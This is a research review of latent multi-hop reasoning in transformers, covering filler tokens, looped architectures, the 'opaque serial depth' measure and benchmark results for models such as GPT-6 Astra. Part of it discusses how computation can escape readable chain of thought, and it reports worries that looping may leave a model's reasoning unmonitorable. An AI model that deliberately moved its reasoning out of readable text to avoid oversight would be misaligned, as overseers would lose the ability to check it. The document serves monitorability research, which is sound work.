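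Such a question looks sequential, but the gain is consistent with the argument about stages, because processing with filler resembles an ordinary single pass with more positions to compute in. Brauer and colleagues applied the output matrix to DeepSeek V3's vectors at every layer and position to see where the intermediate values appear. Without filler, they appear at the answer position, with the first ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, they are spread across the dots but keep the same order from lower to higher layers. When the model writes its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the position where the model writes it.

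A reply to *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* suggests how extra token positions can help with sequential questions. If a model can spread one difficult step over several positions, it may finish that step in fewer layers, leaving more layers for the others.

The model uses the information stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in an intermediate value and moved the stored vectors at 100 dots from the first question to the second. Among the model's possible outputs for the second question, the answer to the first typically rose from about 236th to 15th place. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, so the dots carry only part of the computation.

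### Running the same layers again

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer feeds the vectors from its last layer back into its first and runs the same block of layers again. A block of L layers that runs R times provides LR sequential stages with the weights of only L layers. Every position keeps its full vector from one repeat to the next, and the model writes no text in between.

Looping also helps a network combine facts it has memorised. To find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", an ordinary transformer looks up John Lennon in its lower layers and then has to look up his spouse in its higher ones. If it stored the fact about his spouse only in the lower layers, it can't use that fact for the second step. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on two-step questions whose facts had appeared in training but had never been combined there.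 An ordinary eight-layer network never learned to answer them, but a four-layer block that ran twice did. Chain of thought also makes facts in the lower layers available for the second step, because the written name passes through those layers again.

The shared weights make linear reasoning harder, however, because the network can't distinguish the latest token from earlier ones if every repeat labels new tokens with the same matrix. It needs another way to track its progress. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) describes one in a network that applies a list of memorised relations to a starting entity. One position holds the current entity, and each repeat attends to the next relation in the list. A direction in each relation's vector marks whether the network has already used that relation. When Liang and colleagues replaced the vector of the 14th relation with its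 later, used version, the accuracy of that step fell to 9%. Adding the direction back restored it to 94%, even though the training inputs had at most 12 tokens.

### Trained on five hops, correct up to eight

In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) measured how far beyond its training a network can solve problems by repeating its block. The network decides whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. A mask lets information move only one hop per repeat, as in the network of Petersen and colleagues. The block is a single layer, trained on paths of one to five hops with five to eight repeats.

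At a width of 128, the network answered all questions of up to eight hops correctly if it had at least as many repeats as the path had hops. With one fewer repeat than hops, accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. At ten hops, accuracy stayed at 50% even with 20 repeats. A standard transformer with separate layers reached 77% at six hops and was at chance from eight hops on.

Wider networks did much better at ten hops, so the collapse there didn't come from a lack of sequential stages. With a width of 256, accuracy at ten hops averaged 84% over five runs, and with a width of 384, every run reached at least 88%. No network succeeded at twelve hops.

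Rewarding correct answers after every repeat, instead of only after the last one, made the networks perform worse. These networks scored 65% to 69% on twelve-hop questions after a single repeat, when no information could have travelled that far, so they must have used statistical clues, such as the number of links in a graph. On ten-hop questions, they only guessed.

### Repeats that triple the reach

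The limit of one hop per repeat comes from Chen's mask. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, study a network without it, in which each repeat triples the distance. At the start, row i of a symmetric matrix P describes point i and its direct neighbours. The network uses attention without softmax, which multiplies the matrix H of all current vectors by itself. Leaving out the learned weights and the rescaling, one repeat computes

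$$(HH^\top)H = H^3$$

After t repeats, the network therefore has $P^{3^t}$, which combines up to $3^t$ hops. Eight repeats cover 6,561 hops, compared with eight in Chen's network. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves a matching limit, showing that a simplified transformer with L separate layers can't master paths longer than $3^L$.

Yang and colleagues trained such a block with three repeats on paths of four points. It then correctly identified all connections in paths of 16 points with six repeats, but not with fewer or more. Three repeats already combine 27 hops, but the signal spreads like a random walk, so the far ends of a path are only weakly connected at first. Training for a fixed number of repeats also leaves a slight bias towards connecting every point with every other. Each repeat compounds this bias, so with too many repeats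 the network reports connections that don't exist.

### Opaque serial depth

Chain of thought leaves text that people can read, but the stages that looping adds do not. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this difference by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something readable, such as a written token.

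A model's opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any function that computes one of its readable outputs from the readable items before it. A function's depth is the number of operations in sequence in the shallowest circuit that computes it, where each operation transforms one number or combines two, for instance by adding them. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of the model's parameters, which rules out a giant table of all answers.

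Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations in the network's own computation, which gives an upper bound on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The length of the text has little effect on the bound, and doubling it adds only 20 for the largest model.

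The measure counts sequential stages, regardless of how much work happens within each, and starts a new count at every written token. Long written reasoning therefore barely raises it. If a model fed its last vector back into layer 1 for 1,000 steps without writing tokens, the measure would be about 1,000 times as high. Filler tokens leave it almost unchanged, even though a reader can't tell from the dots what the model is computing at their positions.

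The result depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or considering what training optimised the text for. Later in 2026, Sheffield and colleagues published an alternative definition that turns the second idea into conditions developers can check before training. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. It must not use extra tokens or vectors whose meaning doesn't come from that training, and it must not have been modified to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

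Under this definition, written reasoning still counts as readable if it becomes garbled in later training, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow the text. Sheffield and colleagues also replace the limit on circuit size with a fixed number, $10^{26}$ gates, and allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. They find no figure above 17,000 for any open-weight model with written reasoning. For OpenAI's Astra, they cite the company's chief scientist, who said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

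### Which steps can be regrouped

A chain of reasoning can have more steps than the model has sequential stages. With doubling, ten layers can cover 511 steps in a single pass. Both definitions of opaque serial depth allow for this because they refer to the shallowest circuit, not to the number of steps a person would write down. To show that a model has to write out its reasoning, one has to count the steps and also show that they can't be regrouped into fewer stages.

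Regrouping works well when combining the results for two stretches of text gives a result no larger than either one. For example, suppose a machine reads a text token by token and is always in one of five states. For any stretch of text, a table with five entries gives the final state for each starting state. Joining two such tables gives another with five entries. Sanford and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can simulate any such machine with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the text length.

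Merrill and Sabharwal list more problems that transformers with repeated layers and filler can solve in few stages, including evaluating logical formulas, multiplying a long series of matrices and checking whether two points of a graph are connected. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) reports that d layers are enough to check connectivity in graphs of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points, if some attention heads have no causal mask. Under this formula, 40 layers can handle 1,024 points and 60 layers about a million.

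No such method is known for computations in general. As with Fan and colleagues' programs, the tables grow too quickly. A program with only 100 bits of memory would need about $10^{30}$ entries. The constructions that Sanford and colleagues cite for general computers need a number of stages that grows as a power of the running time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have random outcomes. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in time that grows as a power of the problem's size, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can do it in few stages.

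Merrill and Sabharwal prove that filler tokens and repeated layers can't overcome this limit if the number of repeats grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. The transformer can then solve exactly the problems in the class NC, which parallel computers can solve quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems ordinary computers can solve efficiently are outside NC, but nobody has proved it. London and Kanade note that with written reasoning, two layers are enough to solve every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. However, the model may have to write a token for every step.

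## Large language models: multi-step questions answered in a single pass

A large language model can take the facts for a question from its prompt or from its weights. In the chain task, all facts are in the prompt. Each fact has its own position, where every later layer can read it, and the model can combine facts from two positions before it uses the query token. A memorised fact has no position in the prompt, so the model can look up the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" only after it has found John Lennon.

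Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on both recalled facts and facts given in the prompt, using similar questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. When the models had to recall the facts, Claude Opus 4 got 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions right, and Opus 4.5 did worse. But when the prompt contained a table of all possible facts for each hop, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

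With the tables in the prompt, the model also doesn't have to remember anything, so parallel joining can't account for the whole difference. The model reached these scores only when the prompt repeated the question and the tables. Repetition may help because the second copy of each table comes after a copy of every other table, so the causal mask lets its tokens attend to every fact.

### Learning chains of memorised facts

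Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained networks from scratch on facts about invented people. The larger of their two data sets has 500 people in five equal groups. Each of 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", links each person to a random person in the next group. The network had 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2 model. The training data contained all the facts and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test used other questions about the same people.

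The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts tried, that gave an accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations | Share of all possible questions (500 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With 500 people, each additional hop requires about ten times as many training questions. The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop, so the network learns from a shrinking share of them. Yao and colleagues traced the growing need for training questions to the number of ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

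When the network trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all lengths from the start helped only a little. The small networks that learned the k-hop task also trained on a mixture, but the facts they needed were in the text, so they did not have to memorise them.

To see how the network found its answers, Yao and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the intermediate people from its vectors. Only the last position reliably contained all of them. The researchers then replaced the vector at that position with one from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly affected layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones had an effect in higher layers. The network therefore followed the chain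 one hop at a time at a single position, as in linear reasoning.

Shallower networks support this. Yao and colleagues trained them on the smaller data set, with as many questions as the 12-layer network had needed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Reaching more than 90% accuracy takes three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Linear reasoning on the chain task takes the same numbers of layers. Doubling would take three layers for three hops and four layers for four hops. Because the two schemes differ by only one layer in this range, the accuracies provide little evidence of how depth grows for longer chains.

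### A lower bound that allows doubling

Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops if everything else about the network stays the same. For some sets of relations, a network with width d, H heads per layer and p bits per coordinate needs at least

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for k hops. The theorem assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the person the question starts from.

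The proof bounds how much information the end of the question can receive. The relations come first and the person's name comes near the end, so under the causal mask the tokens for the relations cannot attend to the name. Only the last four tokens (the name, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon) can combine the two. Through attention, they receive at most 4LpdH bits about the relations. Since the weights are the same for every person, these bits must be enough to find the answer for any starting person, so they must describe the whole combined relation.

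Yao and colleagues then construct two relations that give at least $(3/2)^k$ different combined relations when a question chains k of them. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives the bound.

Doubling in the chain task doesn't contradict the theorem, because its lookups depend on the query token. In the eleven-token example, the query token 4 attends to the fact 4→6, while a query token 1 would attend to 1→2. The query position therefore collects only the facts on its own path. For memorised relations, Yao and colleagues see no obvious way for such attention to help. Whether the bound holds without the theorem's assumption is an open question.

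Even with the assumption, the bound does not rule out doubling if the vectors are wide enough. Neighbouring relations could be joined in pairs if each vector held a table of the result for every person, which takes about $N\log_2 N$ bits for N people. The theorem covers at most N−2 hops, so with vectors of that size its lower bound is less than one layer. The bound limits how much information reaches the end of the question, and a wider network can make up for having fewer layers.

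The bound is also very weak for networks of realistic size. With 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16 bits per coordinate, it requires more than one layer only for questions with more than about 1.18 million hops, so it can't explain why the trained networks needed another layer for each hop from two to four. Yao and colleagues mention another argument, based on a standard conjecture, that depth must grow with k for some relations, but it doesn't show how fast.

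### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Language models often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) taught invented facts to several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they sometimes could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

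A model can know both facts and still fail a two-hop question. A likely reason is that it has stored the second fact only in its lower layers, where the second hop can't use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on single facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if training had included the second fact in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact had appeared only on its own. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

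In this network, the lower layers produced the intermediate result by layer 5. For a question about a single fact, that result is the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix could reproduce almost exactly what the upper layers did for single facts, but not for two-hop questions. Training on single facts therefore did not require the upper layers to learn a lookup that starts from an intermediate result. Running the same four layers twice solved the problem, consistent with Kohli and colleagues' findings on looped networks.

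Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a similar eight-layer network to combine facts that had never appeared in a combination during training, and they did so by changing only the training data. They added a second version of each individual fact, in which a placeholder token moved the relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-hop question. This worked only if the facts used in two-hop training also appeared in the new format and the two-hop questions themselves stayed in the training data. Whether the method extends to three or more hops is unknown.

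### Family relations in the prompt

Storage in the wrong layers is less of an obstacle when the facts are in the prompt. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave language models short stories about families. A two-hop story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. It ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter".

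This task should suit parallel reasoning. The model has to learn general rules, such as that a son's sister is a daughter, but it can apply them to any two neighbouring relations. The result is usually another single relation, so the model doesn't have to store a growing list.

Curth and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on stories of two to ten hops. They applied the output matrix to the vectors of each layer to see at which layer the answer became readable. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly at every length.

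They also changed one relation in a story and restored the original vector at a single position and layer. If this brings back the original answer, the information about that relation passes through that point. In longer stories, the models generally began moving information out of its original position at an earlier layer, so they spread the work over more layers. In longer stories about siblings, but not in those with more varied relations, the information also reached the last position at an earlier layer on average. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

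GPT-2 and Pythia models gave clearer results after further training on 1,000 stories. For some models, this training changed all the weights, and for others it made only small adjustments to the attention matrices. Both kinds of training produced models that solved new stories of two to ten hops and used more layers to combine information in longer ones. Models with all their weights changed used more of their depth, and their answers to longer stories emerged in later layers. But they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the models with small adjustments kept their accuracy.

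After this training, the models also began combining relations before the end of the story, which resembles parallel reasoning. Information about earlier relations moved to later relation words, such as "brother" or "uncle", and to some of the tokens in between. Part of it then moved from there to the last position.

However, it doesn't show that the joined segments doubled in length from layer to layer. In the published examples, the facts are in chain order, so the position of each relation word could simply add its own relation to those collected at the previous one. Models may also be able to use shortcuts on long stories. The family trees have only three generations, so long stories must contain many siblings, and another brother or sister usually leaves the answer unchanged. The trained models paid less attention to sibling relations than to parents and uncles. A model that mostly counts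 generations up and down could therefore do well without following every link.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

For memorised facts, the usual account is that a model finds the first intermediate answer in its lower layers and uses it in the higher ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as an internal chain of thought spread across the layers. It cites Biran and colleagues, who found that models often fail on two-hop questions because they complete the first hop too late. Moving vectors from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected such errors.

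In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different order in longer questions. They tested Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J on questions of two to four hops, using only those where the model could answer the question and recall each fact it involved. At every layer, they took the vectors at the name the question starts from and at the question's last token, and copied each into a separate prompt that led the model to describe its contents in words. The table gives the results for Llama 3, which has 32 layers.

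| Hops | First intermediate answer readable at the starting name (average layer) | Final answer readable at the last token (average layer) | Questions in which the final answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

At the last token of four-hop questions, the answers became readable in reverse order. The final answer appeared around layer 4, the third intermediate answer around layer 6, the second around layer 13 and the first around layer 19. If the model completed one hop after another, the final answer couldn't become readable before the first intermediate answer, on which it depends.

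Liu and colleagues' explanation for this is that the early layers recall many related facts, and attention in later layers selects the answer from them. Because the last token comes after all the relations in the question, the model may find likely answers there before it has worked through the chain. They compare this to intuition. Shalev and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that several reasoning processes run in parallel inside language models. In both cases, "parallel" means that several possible answers or routes are active at once, not that the model joins neighbouring facts as in the chain task.

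The early answers had some influence on the output. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing the starting name did. In Llama 3, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect.

The reversal is also less general than the four-hop result for Llama 3 suggests. On four-hop questions in GPT-J, the first intermediate answer at the starting name appeared around layer 5, before the final answer, which appeared around layer 9 on average. In Llama 3, the final answer's average lead of 1.4 layers shrank to 0.8 or 0.2 when Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question. The selection of questions may matter too. Llama 3 answered only 275 of the 840 sampled four-hop questions correctly, and these may include many whose answers are easy to guess from the wording.

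Guessing is a serious problem in this kind of test. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models then combined the two facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so depth alone can't explain the difference.

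The staged account therefore fits many two-hop questions, but on longer questions models don't always work through the hops in order. An early guess at the answer is enough to explain the reversal, even if the model doesn't join segments.

### How many hops current models manage

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did best in Greenblatt's test of memorised facts, answering 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. GPT-4 had scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The questions had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

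Gemini got these figures with the help of filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. Greenblatt also asked models to add up several memorised numbers, such as ages and atomic numbers, which can be recalled independently. The models did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Recalling many facts at once is apparently hard even when none depends on another.

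OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed more steps in a single pass. In September 2026, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, using 24 prompts and running each at least 20 times per model. Four of the prompts end with the same three steps. Starting from a capital city, the model has to find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe the city more and more indirectly.

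| How the question identifies the city | Lookups | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The tests were informal and used a few handwritten questions, and a model may have memorized some of the combinations. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

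*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly in a simpler lookup task with longer chains, of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The facts needed for the task are apparently in the prompt.

The same tests cover many other tasks, which are compared by how long they take people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning had been growing about half as fast as the length they can do with it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about three minutes. The estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, but it is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on ten of the tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds much higher scores than before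 on tasks that require serial reasoning, including the lookup task.

These hop counts can't be converted into hops per layer because Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes safety experts who worry that other companies will copy the design and extend it until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

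The number of sequential stages probably doesn't fully explain Astra's lead. OpenAI puts Astra's opaque serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet GPT-4 could rarely combine even two memorised facts. Subramani suggests that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose small network could use its facts for the second hop once it ran the same layers twice. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than recurrence. Subramani finds this unconvincing without a mechanism for the additional lookups. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the disagreement, because the models may differ in many other ways.

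### Testing for doubling in a large model

None of these studies shows joined segments doubling in length in a large pretrained model, and the hop counts don't require it. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, enough for 31 steps with linear reasoning on the chain task, while the longest chains in the lookup task have ten hops. A model could handle all of these chains by taking one step per layer.

The studies also don't show whether the order of the facts affects large models as it affected Tian and colleagues' small ones. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment on arithmetic without written steps in which shuffling the premises made accuracy collapse, but those models had learned a shortcut that treats operations as if their order didn't matter, and it worked only for a fixed template. That is a different effect from one position collecting segments from both sides.

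A test for doubling would need an ordinary model without loops, a prompt that lists facts about arbitrary tokens, and chains with more steps than the model has layers. If the model answered correctly, linear reasoning could not explain the result. Sorting the questions by fact order, and blocking individual attention links as Tian and colleagues did, could then show whether the answers depend on segments joined at the fact positions.
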